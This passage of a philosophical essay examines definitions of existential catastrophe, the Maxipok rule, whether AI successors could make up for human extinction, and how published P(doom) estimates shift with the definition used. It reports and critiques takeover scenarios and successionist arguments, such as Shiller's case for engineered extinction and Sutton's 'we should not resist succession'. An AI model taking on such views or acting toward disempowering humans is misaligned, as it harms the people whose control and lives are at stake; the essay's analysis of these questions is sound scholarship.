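Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a simpler version of the same accounting. It treats the value of the future as roughly the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, multiplied by how well things go if we do. Improving either factor therefore makes improving the other more valuable. In an online discussion, MacAskill imagined someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 90 percent and expects other avoidable problems to remove half the value of any future without a takeover.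 The future is then worth only 5 percent of what it could be. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise this to 50 percent. Halving both problems would raise it to 41 percent and would probably be much easier.

This is a good argument for working on both, but the two aren't equally urgent on these figures. Halving only the takeover risk would bring the future to 27.5 percent of its potential value, while halving only the other losses would bring it to 7.5 percent. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely would get a very different result.

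The Maxipok formula also treats every existential catastrophe as equally bad, so it leaves out the value of making one less bad. This matters for AI because, as MacAskill observed in the same discussion, people might be able to raise the chance of things going well even after an AI takeover.

### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption that Bostrom's e-mail pointed to "Dichotomy". According to Dichotomy, nearly all the differences that intelligent life originating with humans could make to the value of the universe are clustered tightly around either zero or some very high value, and nothing anyone does could produce an outcome outside these two clusters.

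If this is true, Maxipok follows with two modest further assumptions. The first is that people can change the chance of ending up in the bad cluster, and the second is that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between clusters. Almost all the good that the best actions do must then come from their existential impact. The world-government case could not arise, because nothing could make the whole future 5 percent worse.

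There are three serious arguments for Dichotomy, although it looks implausible at first because a dictator with permanent control of the world could make it wonderful, hellish or anything in between.

#### Good societies might converge

Bostrom suggested, in his reply to Beckstead, that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a society that starts out reasonably decent would keep correcting its mistakes and end up close to the best one possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures anything that comes close enough. A civilisation good enough to reach 1 percent of the possible value might be bound to reach 90 percent.

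They see many ways for a civilisation to escape. An immortal dictator might find out what is morally best and not care. If learning the truth would change the dictator's goals, the dictator could avoid learning it. Freer societies might also fail to discover what is best, or discover it but prefer their own interests, or find that earlier decisions prevented them from acting on it. Competition between societies could push them all in one direction, but people who understood the process might agree to stop it.

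A more economic version of the argument starts from the claim that most people's selfish wants run out fairly quickly, while a wish to do good may not. Suppose that once somebody has spent x units on themselves, a further unit brings them a benefit of 100/x, while each unit spent on doing good always brings a benefit of 1. With 200 units, they spend half on themselves. With a billion, they keep only 100 and spend the rest on doing good. If future people are rich enough, even those with a weak wish to do good would devote nearly everything to it.

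But some selfish desires have no limit. MacAskill and Assadi mention the desires to live as long as possible and to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. One person who wants to be the richest alive needs only limited wealth, but if many people want this, together they will want ever more. And people who sincerely give their wealth to moral causes may have the wrong morality and, for example, fill the universe with temples to their god.

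A reader of the paper's online summary, *Against Maxipok*, defended convergence on this last point, arguing that people who want to do whatever is right, without being committed to a particular answer, should come to agree as they share evidence and arguments. That seems reasonable for such people. But the same reader noted that it doesn't apply when one person simply wants to help chickens and another simply wants to help cows, because no new information would settle their dispute. Real moral commitments are often more like this second case. People could also come to agree and still be wrong.

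#### Value might have a ceiling

A nearly perfect future may not be very hard to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "Common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little suffering among animals or other beings. Most people would refuse to trade a guarantee of this future for a 0.1 percent chance of an even better one, however good, and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. If they are choosing by expected value, they must think no future is more than a thousand times as good as this utopia.

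One theory with such a ceiling adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a function that rises towards a limit, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). If the utopia's total well-being is 3 on a suitable scale, its value is tanh(3), or about 0.995, just below the limit of 1. A future a million times larger could be only half a percent better. A ceiling also means that people need not make huge sacrifices for tiny chances of astronomical rewards.

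To support Dichotomy, the ceiling must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already, or there would be little left to gain by protecting the future. A theory of this kind also makes the right choice today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on how many flourishing aliens exist, because these affect how close the universe already is to the ceiling. If there are a great many aliens, anything humans do is a very short step along the curve. Any curve is nearly straight over such a short distance, so for practical purposes value would have no ceiling.

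The worst difficulty concerns bad futures. A utopia ten times as large may not seem ten times as good, but a hell with ten times as many victims does seem about ten times as bad. If goodness has an upper limit but badness has none, bad futures can differ enormously in how bad they are, and making a terrible one less terrible could be the best thing anyone can do. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach, which is higher than the earlier figure of 400 billion billion stars, but the argument works with either. If one solar system is enough for a utopia close to the limit, a hell that used all of them could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a minute chance of such a hell would then make human survival worse than extinction in expectation, so the theory would recommend extinction, which Maxipok was meant to prevent.

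One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought hells on this scale were very unlikely, because beings whose lives were not worth living would end them. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates as a threat. The argument assumes that the victims can end their lives, but their creators might not allow it.

#### The best might be far better than the rest

The remaining argument rests on the assumption that one use of matter and energy produces vastly more value than any other likely use. It doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". For someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, it might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If a civilisation doesn't make valorium, its future is worth almost nothing compared with what it could have been. In their exact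 version, the good but ordinary uses of resources must be worth on average less than a thousandth as much as the very best.

Valuable outcomes have to be compared with the things future people are likely to do, not with all possible arrangements of matter. Nearly all of those arrangements are worthless, but that doesn't show that people are unlikely to produce valuable ones. General Motors makes cars even though only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of metal are cars.

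The evidence from human experience is mixed on how much better the best experiences are than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. Both could be true, since holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

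MacAskill and Assadi also offer a test, in which you choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and ten years that feel like nothing, except for three days of the best experience possible. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is well over a thousand times better than the best they have known should take the three days, but few people would. Still, humans did not evolve to be happy. An animal can lose everything in a minute by being killed, but nothing it can gain in a minute matters as much, which may be why we feel agony more easily than rapture. Other kinds of mind might be capable of much better experiences. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, and I see little in this evidence to move anyone far from that position.

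### A divided universe, and doubt about all of this

Even if valorium exists, different groups may end up with different parts of the universe. Star systems are very far apart and may be easy to defend, so whoever settles one first might keep it. If groups that make valorium hold 30 percent of the resources and the rest make nothing of much worth, the future achieves about 30 percent of the possible value. That share could be anywhere between zero and 100 percent. Value may also be partly lost because individuals spend some of their wealth on what is best and some on themselves. Raising the share of value achieved from 30 to 31 percent would do as much good as removing a 1 percent risk of extinction from a future that would otherwise achieve all the possible value. But it would not be a "drastic" change in humanity's potential, so it would not count as reducing existential risk.

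One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, who was sympathetic to the idea that the best uses far exceed the rest, accepted this point. The commenter thought that the future would be worth very little unless people first reflected carefully on what to do with it, but that if they used only a fraction of their resources as that reflection recommended, they would still get the same fraction of the value. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if the universe is divided among a vast number of groups, their differences should average out, and most futures in which humanity survives long enough to spread will be worth about the same. That would support Dichotomy. But the differences average out only if the groups go wrong independently. If they all inherit their values from the same few societies on Earth, a change in those societies before humanity spreads would shift the average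 everywhere.

MacAskill and Assadi also object that nobody knows whether any of the three arguments is right. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50 percent chance of being true, and spreads the other 50 percent across futures of every quality, should give middling futures a fair chance overall.

Even if Dichotomy is probably false, perhaps people should act as if it were true, provided far more is at stake when it is. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the best uses of resources are ten times as good as ordinary ones, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they are a thousand times as good. If ordinary uses are worth the same either way, the best uses are worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 times as much on average, and 100 of that 109 comes from the less likely view.

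However, the same reasoning also applies to multiples above a thousand. A 1 percent chance that the best is 100,000 times as good would add another 1,000 to the average, and a still smaller chance that it is ten billion times as good would add far more. The average grows without limit, and the most extreme theory always dominates it. The calculation also assumes a common scale for comparing theories of value, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

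### Replies from defenders of the threshold

The most substantial published reply came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed the expected-value definition with Ord. In remarks collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he objected to asking whether Maxipok is "false". He argued that a rule of thumb is neither true nor false, and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow. Bostrom had called Maxipok a rule of thumb "at best". On Cotton-Barratt's account, MacAskill and Assadi refute a stronger claim, that nearly everyone trying to do the most good should be guided by Maxipok in nearly every case. He rejects that claim too. In his earlier post *Beyond Maxipok*, he argued that avoiding existential risk is necessary but not sufficient for a good long-term outcome, and that people should also aim for institutions able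 to reflect well on where to go next.

Cotton-Barratt also offers a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most things that could be locked in with predictable effects on the long-term future, and that lead away from the best outcomes, would leave the world less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. Such a lock-in would itself be an existential catastrophe, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent it. He allows exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. He presents the weaker version as an intuition and gives little argument for it, but it is much easier to believe than the strict version. If it is true, cases like the world-government one are rare.

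Cotton-Barratt also objected on practical grounds that people need a better rule of thumb before they give up the one they have, and that showing better actions exist isn't enough. MacAskill and Assadi do suggest some actions, including treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and spreading control of advanced AI among many countries and companies. They also propose that people concentrate on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. This is also a threshold, but it only identifies what deserves attention and doesn't treat everything on one side of it as equally good. Cotton-Barratt argued that they hadn't shown that working on these things would do more good than following Maxipok.

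It is very hard to know which small changes would last. Beckstead admitted that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, and he therefore favoured broad improvements, such as better education and political systems, over specific plans. A sceptic could instead conclude that we should focus on preventing extinction, whose permanence nobody disputes. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) draw a similar distinction between the standard case for protecting the far future, which concerns a small set of risks, and the more ambitious claim that there are many ways to improve it. According to a passage quoted in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, it is much less clear how much progress people can make on improving the future beyond survival, and if the argument fails, it fails on this point.

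MacAskill and Assadi point out that if nothing short of extinction has lasting effects, people should maximise only the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives, rather than follow Maxipok. AIs that killed everyone and carried on would be such a civilisation, so this rule would give no reason to prevent an AI takeover. Anyone who wants Maxipok to cover permanent tyrannies and AI takeovers must already believe that some things short of extinction can last.

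Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* defended the threshold as a basis for cooperation. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should shape the future. This advantage applies mostly to the narrow definition, since Maxipok would also require these countries to agree on which regimes count as permanent dystopias.

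### Three outcomes without a line

If AIs rule permanently while humans live well in the solar system, whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what happens to the rest of the universe. MacAskill and Assadi describe a misaligned AI that conserves humans as we have conserved giant pandas and creates a future of almost no value, and they count this as an existential catastrophe. But there are many possibilities between that and a good future. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, that humanity would otherwise have had the whole reachable universe, and that the AIs waste whatever they keep. Leaving humans either 5 or 9 percent of it would then be a catastrophe by Greaves's 90 percent threshold. Maxipok gives no reason to prefer the larger share, although it is worth nearly twice as much. If value instead reaches its maximum with few resources, the loss may be small in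 both cases.

A lasting human dictatorship could fall almost anywhere on the scale. The earlier examples gave it a value of 1, but a dictator who wanted to do good could produce a future worth nearly 100, and one who enjoyed cruelty could produce one far worse than extinction. Regimes worth 5, −5 and −500 are all existential catastrophes by the usual thresholds. If loss is measured by degree, the differences between these regimes may matter more than the gap between the mildest one and extinction, so making an unavoidable tyranny less harsh could be as important as preventing one.

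If humanity stays near today's level until Earth becomes uninhabitable, one can measure the loss by asking how much better things could have gone, without having to find an event that caused it, as Greaves's definition requires. Suppose the Common-sense utopia is the standard, both futures last equally long, and every life is equally good. Eight billion people at a time would then have 8 percent of the utopia's value, a loss of 92 percent. With ten billion people, the loss would be exactly 90 percent, and a rounding error could decide whether it counted as a catastrophe. Lives in the utopia would also be better than most lives today, so the true shortfall would be larger, and larger still if animals continued to suffer at the present scale for hundreds of millions of years. Partial improvements would also count. For example, people who had decided never to leave Earth would raise the expected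 value of the future by letting each generation reconsider, whether or not any later generation chose to go.

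## Whether AI successors could make up for the loss of humans

Suppose AIs kill every human and then build a civilisation of happy, inventive minds that spreads through the galaxy. This is an existential catastrophe under the species definition, because no humans are left, but it may not be one under Bostrom's, because intelligent life from Earth is flourishing. Conversely, humans live on in comfort in Nesov's future, but many people who use the broad definition would call it an existential catastrophe if the AIs did nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

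Two people can therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct and still want opposite things. The philosopher Émile Torres, who studies the ethics of human extinction, points out that one may use "humanity" to mean only *Homo sapiens*, while the other also includes any descendants with the right properties and may be trying to build the ones that will replace our species.

### Which minds would count

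Writers who count AIs as part of "humanity" use different criteria. Bostrom's wording requires only intelligence, while Greaves also requires sentience. Ord includes any new moral agents that humans give rise to. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes his reason, which is that humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons and arguments. In joint work, Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status.

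Humans have both properties, so nobody has had to choose between them, but AIs might have only one. An AI that weighed moral arguments carefully but felt nothing would be part of humanity for Ord but not a survivor for Greaves. An AI that felt joy and pain but didn't respond to moral arguments would be a survivor for Greaves but not part of humanity for Ord.

Successors could pass the test and still have a worthless or terrible future. Bostrom's definition also covers the drastic loss of potential, so AIs that filled the galaxies with something worthless would bring about an existential catastrophe even though they are intelligent life from Earth. The sentient-life definition doesn't cover loss of potential. If the successors were sentient and suffered constantly, nothing would have gone extinct under that definition, although an empty galaxy would be better. The value of the successors'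 future therefore matters more than whether they should be called "human".

*Are existential risks just about humanity?* considers a definition that doesn't mention humanity, on which an existential catastrophe is the destruction of the universe's long-term potential for value. Its author doubts that this quite works, because there may be moral agents who don't descend from humans. If aliens could still create great value, the universe would keep its potential even if everyone on Earth died.

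### The case that successors could carry the value

If humans matter because of their intelligence and their capacity for well-being, as Greaves argues, AIs that had both could carry on whatever made the human future valuable. She also imagines AIs that have no feelings but create other beings with good lives. Those AIs would matter only as a means, like hospital incubators.

Shiller's 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* goes much further and argues that people ought to bring about the replacement. It starts from the principle that people have strong reason to make life much better for later generations when doing so requires little sacrifice. Shiller thinks people will plausibly be able to make artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose, and so could make creatures whose lives are better than ours. Shiller concludes that "we should engineer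 our extinction" and leave Earth's resources to these creatures.

Someone who cares only about how good future lives are will find this argument hard to reject. But for many people, having no human children or grandchildren would be a considerable loss. The argument also depends on designers being able to choose what their creatures are like, which AI companies can't do at present. They train their models rather than specifying each trait, and the results often surprise them. Even if Shiller is right about the creatures he describes, his conclusion doesn't apply to the AIs that people now know how to build.

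The philosopher John Danaher makes a gentler case, drawing on Samuel Scheffler's idea that people's lives have meaning partly because others will live on after them, which Scheffler calls a collective afterlife. Danaher argues that "artificial offspring", beings we construct with a mix of human and non-human qualities, could provide this, perhaps better than biological children can. A society could create these new minds without its humans dying out, just as a couple can adopt a child without giving up the children they already have.

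### What the successors might be like

The common argument that machines can become very intelligent doesn't show that they would feel anything. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), saying that thinking is fundamentally information processing, so it can run on silicon as well as in a brain. Someone could accept this and still doubt that silicon can support experience. In a discussion on Häggström's blog, Torres denied that everything that matters, including consciousness, comes down to patterns of information flow. If Torres is right, AIs could surpass humans at every task and might still be unable to experience or enjoy anything.

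It would be hard to find out whether AI successors had feelings. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any, so what it says about its own feelings is weak evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose a good human future is worth 100, a future of flourishing AIs is worth 150 because they get more happiness out of the same resources, and a future of AIs that feel nothing is worth 0. If there is a 50 percent chance that the AIs are conscious, replacing humanity has an expected value of 75, which is less than the 100 from keeping humans. The chance would have to exceed two-thirds for replacement to have the higher expected value.

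Conscious AIs might also do nothing worthwhile. *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (Häggström, 2026) describes the default result of building a misaligned superintelligence with Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else. This explains why it might kill people, but not whether the "something else" would have any value. An AI with aims its makers did not intend might try to make other AIs happy, or it might pursue something as pointless as paperclips. There is little reason to expect an aim that arose by accident in training to be a good one.

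Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and do it. Häggström lists four conditions that would have to hold for this to save us. An objectively true morality must exist, any sufficiently intelligent being must be able to know it, knowing it must compel that being to act on it, and that morality must favour humans. If each condition has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 6 percent.

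Häggström warns that the last condition could fail because the true morality might require sacrificing humans to a "hedonium apocalypse", in which an AI rearranges all available matter to produce as much pleasure as possible. A person who thinks that only pleasure matters would have to call this the best possible future, and would need only the first three conditions to hold, which has a 12.5 percent chance on the same figures. Almost everyone else would call it a disaster. More knowledge about AI wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides already agree about what the AI does.

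### Three views of extinction

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. They disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards also matters, and Torres sorts their answers into three positions.

On *equivalence views*, whether AI successors could make up for the loss of humans doesn't matter, because extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. If a superintelligence murdered everyone, that would be the worst of all catastrophes, because it would have the most victims. But if it used good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out over the next 120 years, nothing bad would have happened. A sudden and painless killing is harder to judge. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death does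 not harm the person who dies may see little wrong with it, but most people would think it very wrong. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and adds that the last people might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, since they couldn't take comfort in knowing that humanity would go on.

On *further-loss views*, the absence of humans is also bad, and many who hold such a view think it is by far the worst part of extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Utilitarians usually care about the loss of future happiness, but others mourn the end of art and friendship, or of projects that take many generations, such as a complete science of the universe. They might also regret that nobody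 would remember the dead. People who hold these views would regret extinction even if an AI brought it about by persuasion alone.

*Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if there were no humans, because life involves too much suffering or because humans do too much damage to other living things. Most of them still condemn killing, so they would be horrified if an AI killed everyone, but they would think the world was better off afterwards.

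Only further-loss views imply that human extinction would leave much for AI successors to make up for. On an equivalence view, a voluntary extinction involves no loss, and a violent one harms its victims, who gain nothing from the happiness of later AIs. A pro-extinctionist who thinks that existence is mostly suffering would have reason to dread conscious successors, who might suffer in far greater numbers than humans ever did. On a further-loss view, whether AIs could make up for the loss depends on what one thinks has been lost. Happy AIs might replace happy humans for someone who adds up happiness, and they might also complete humanity's work in physics, but it is less clear that they could replace human families.

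If we judge a very large future by adding up happiness, we reach the uncomfortable conclusion that murdering everyone alive hardly affects the sum. Suppose the future could hold 10²³ good lives, whether human or AI. Eight billion is less than one ten-trillionth of that. If the AIs' future were better than ours by a trillionth, the gain would equal a hundred billion lives, more than ten times the number of people they had killed. A future worse by a trillionth would lose just as much. A critic can conclude that adding up lives is the wrong way to judge such a future. Another possible response is that some acts are wrong however good their results.

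If an existential catastrophe is defined as a loss of long-run value, the killing of eight billion people might not count as one, which is why the phrase "not an existential catastrophe" can sound so callous. Häggström now considers arguments that appeal to the distant future an impractical detour. He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now when an AI threatens to kill everyone we know by 2030.

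### Attachment to humans

Many people want humans in particular to continue, even if AIs could live better lives. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on LessWrong, defends this as a kind of territoriality. It argues that you may have goals "just because you have them", and that you and your descendants may go on living and holding power even if somebody has "proved" that something else would be more optimal. Similarly, parents don't offer to exchange their child for a more gifted one, and nobody thinks this means they misjudge the value of talent.

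A commenter called the position self-defeating, because the essay might itself prove that a future with humans in power is better. But people can be entitled to keep something even when keeping it isn't best for the world, such as a house that a larger family could make better use of. This partiality doesn't contradict Greaves, who sets out to describe the impartial point of view, but it does mean that humans could have good reasons to resist a replacement that an impartial observer would welcome.

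People may also be attached to something larger than the species. The philosophical paper *'Humanity'* discusses a case from Johann Frick in which the species survives but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". The loss seems to include people's knowledge of past and future generations and their ties to them. If humanity is partly a tradition, AIs might be able to inherit it. A model trained on human writing has, in one sense, absorbed more of the past than any living person. It is less certain whether the model would care about that past or feel any tie to the writers.

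### Those who welcome replacement

Häggström calls the belief that AIs should take humanity's place "AI successionism" and says it is a minority view. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier also says few people hold it, but warns that they occupy "stations of great influence". The article names Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, as a possible proponent. It also names the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who says the purpose of AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind.

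Dietrich's *After The Humans Are Gone* argues that people should build intelligent machines and then make themselves extinct, and that this would be the best thing that could happen to humans and to other living things. This is at least arguable for other living things, provided the machines treat the planet better than people have, but it is hard to see how extinction could be good for humans.

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial, error and reward. The abstract of a talk by Sutton, in *The future of AI*, describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", which people should embrace with courage and pride. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said "it's our choice" whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements or to be horrified because they are not us.

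Patel replied that the Nazis were humans too, and that people would rightly worry about handing power to a generation of them. Sutton answered that most of humanity has little influence over events anyway, and that people who think the present is as bad as he does will be more open to change. Patel asked what kind of change it would be. That seems the right question, since the Bolshevik Revolution, Patel's own example, was also a change. We can't predict how AIs will behave by calling them our children, though doing so may change how we feel about them.

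*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionist ideas spread because they are comforting. It is painful to think about how fast AI is advancing and what it might do, and seeing the replacement of humans as heroic or inevitable takes the pain away. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that successionists are wrong. One could explain the opposite view the same way, since it is comforting to believe that the universe would be poorer without us.

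Häggström has also written against people who welcome humanity's end. He argues that companies that risk it, whatever they hope for, have no right to decide for everyone else. He imagines a taxi driver who asks the family in the car whether he can jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing them all. Häggström writes that Sam Altman, by contrast, has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be putting at risk.

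### Chosen and imposed

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* reports that he has also said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". These remarks are hard to reconcile, because people's agreement doesn't count for much if they should not resist, and an inevitable succession would happen with or without it.

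Genuine consent is also hard to define. In medicine, each patient can refuse. Häggström concedes that giving everyone on Earth a veto would in effect forbid any project that affects many people, but anything weaker takes away the right to opt out, which informed consent is supposed to protect. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Solving the alignment problem would not be enough for him, because he thinks people would still have a right not to have their lives suddenly uprooted.

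A majority vote seems enough to impose a new tax, but hardly enough to replace humanity with other kinds of minds, since that would end the families of people who voted against it. If only those who want to become other kinds of minds do so, nobody needs a veto. *Homo sapiens* would then disappear only if the dissenters in every generation eventually chose to do the same.

They might do so because AIs had persuaded them. The commenter on *Alignment and succession* asked why someone who expects to be correctly convinced in 50 years, without being tricked or addicted, shouldn't change their mind now. But people who have been tricked usually think they were correctly convinced. People advised by an AI far cleverer than any human may have no way to tell good arguments from manipulation, so Torres's case of extinction by honest persuasion could look exactly like extinction by fraud.

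AI could also displace people without killing them. *Varieties of doom* describes a future in which no human desire is better satisfied by another human than by a machine. Everyone might help bring this about by choosing a machine's company one evening after another, without wanting a world in which people don't need each other. Torres expects a worse outcome, arguing that biological people would have no say in a world run by digital minds and would eventually disappear. On this view, predicting such a world with approval is much the same as wanting humanity replaced.

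### The verdicts on replacement

The fifth outcome, in which people freely become other minds or give way to them, appears here in two versions, alongside a case in which flourishing AIs replace people against their will.

| Definition | Chosen, and the successors flourish | Chosen, and the successors feel nothing | Forced, and the successors flourish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of the species | Yes, once no *Homo sapiens* remain | Yes, once no *Homo sapiens* remain | Yes |
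| Extinction of sentient life | No | Yes, unless they create beings who can feel | No |
| Loss of potential or expected value | No, if their future is worth about as much as ours | Yes, unless they create something of comparable value | No, if their future is worth about as much as ours |
| Permanent disempowerment | No, if people knew what they were choosing | No, if people knew what they were choosing | Yes |
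| Loss of value by degree | Little loss, or a gain | Nearly total loss, unless they create something of value | Little long-run loss, or a gain |

Definitions based on value and on control classify the cases in the last two columns in opposite ways. Under a value definition, the loss of humans can fall short of an existential catastrophe if their successors create enough value, even if those successors seized power by murder. Under a control definition, it is a catastrophe unless humans consented. Carlsmith's premise about unintended disempowerment falls between the two, because he asks both whether humans meant to give up power and whether the result would be bad.

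Some of these disputes would narrow if people knew more about AI minds. If researchers somehow established that AIs would be conscious, live well and treat each other decently, Greaves could say that replacement need not be an existential catastrophe, and Torres's doubt about consciousness would be resolved. But Häggström would still want to know who had agreed to the replacement, and the case for attachment in *Alignment and succession* would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on humans being better. If researchers found instead that AIs feel nothing, Shiller's argument would no longer support replacing humans with them, because it requires the replacements to have better lives than ours.

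Even people who would welcome better successors have a reason to wait until someone learns whether the AIs are conscious. In the earlier example, replacing humanity at once was worth 75 and keeping humans was worth 100. If people could find out first, they would hand over only to conscious AIs, for an average of 125 before subtracting whatever is lost by waiting. If nobody ever finds a test for consciousness, the chance that the AIs are conscious stays at 50 percent, and on these figures humans should not hand over.

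## How far the probability changes with the definition

Two people can expect the same future and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe, because one counts only extinction and the other also counts a future in which people live comfortably but under AI control. If everyone dies, humans have also lost control, so permanent disempowerment must be at least as probable as extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the general point in *AI Survival Stories* that doom is less probable under a stricter definition. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which AIs hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, so they would classify much of what Nesov fears as survival.

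In published estimates, the gap in probability between definitions ranges from about three percentage points to more than seventy. Its size can't be worked out by logic alone.

### One person's numbers

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, published a set of estimates because people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast. He estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover. Within ten years of the arrival of AI good enough to make human labour obsolete, he estimated a 20 percent chance that most humans would die and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future.

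The three numbers overlap, and Christiano supplied enough detail to rebuild them:

| What goes wrong | Most humans die | Most humans live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Other mass deaths, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | – | 9% |
| Other permanent mistakes, for example a lasting dystopia | – | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

In more than half of the futures that Christiano considered ruined, most people are still alive. He split the takeover row into a 15 percent chance that humans build AI systems that take over, and a 7 percent chance that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that do.

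The table doesn't give Christiano's probability of extinction. He explained that by "most" he meant more than half, so his probability that everyone dies must be below 20 percent, but he didn't say how far below. If existential risk means humanity losing control, his answer is at least 22 percent. It is higher if humanity counts as in control only when people in general have a say, because some of the dystopias in the third row would be ruled by humans. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions match the 46 percent figure most closely.

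These numbers are old, and Christiano told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. He said that he might answer 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next. That makes any single number a weak basis for conclusions. The order of the totals is more reliable because it follows from which futures each one includes.

Assumptions about what people will do can affect an estimate as much as the definition can. Christiano's estimates allowed for the efforts he expected people to make to avoid a takeover. Without any such effort, he thought the chance that human-built systems would take over would be about 50 percent instead of 15. He added that "no effort" was hard to define, because companies would fix some of the problem just to make their products work.

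Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 and repeated part of this structure without the numbers. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of ...", but said only that "most people could die" in that case. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted both remarks.

### Other people's gaps

Nesov's estimates differ much more between definitions. In 2026 he put extinction at 15 to 30 percent and guessed that about nine-tenths of the remaining futures would end in permanent disempowerment. If extinction is 15 percent likely, disempowerment without extinction is 76.5 percent likely (0.9 × 85), for a total of 91.5 percent. If extinction is 30 percent likely, the total is 93 percent. Doubling the chance of extinction adds only 1.5 percentage points to the total because most of the added extinction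 risk comes from futures already counted as disempowerment.

He gave these figures in reply to someone who had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 40 percent. Nesov asked what the other 60 percent looked like, and whether humanity would end up with galaxies or a few "server racks". The other participant answered that, without a takeover, they didn't expect humans to lose out to AIs that nobody had chosen as successors. Nesov thought AIs could end up with nearly everything through ordinary growth and trade. The two disagree about what is likely to happen, but comparing their figures for extinction or takeover would not have shown this.

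Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is near the other extreme. According to a listener, he told the podcast *Doom Debates* that his P(doom) was about 12 percent and that he gave extinction by 2050 at least 9 percent. Extinction by 2050 would therefore make up at least three-quarters of his P(doom). The listener thought that share much too high and offered 60 percent for doom and 10 percent for extinction by 2050, a ratio of one in six. So the two nearly agree on the chance of extinction by 2050, though their P(doom)s differ by a factor of five.

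A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, arrived at a far lower figure by multiplying five steps. The reviewer gave 90 percent to people building superintelligent agents, 30 percent to ordinary training failing to align them, 30 percent to better methods failing too, 40 percent to nobody shutting AI down after a near miss, and 80 percent to the AI being strong enough to succeed:

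0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

The review first describes this 2.6 percent as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, then later as the chance of extinction from misalignment, which should be smaller because it excludes disempowerment. The reviewer also gave about an 8 percent chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, for instance through people's use of it, and thought that most of the value at stake would be lost in mediocre futures that neither figure covers. The 2.6 percent figure alone therefore understates the reviewer's concern about the future.

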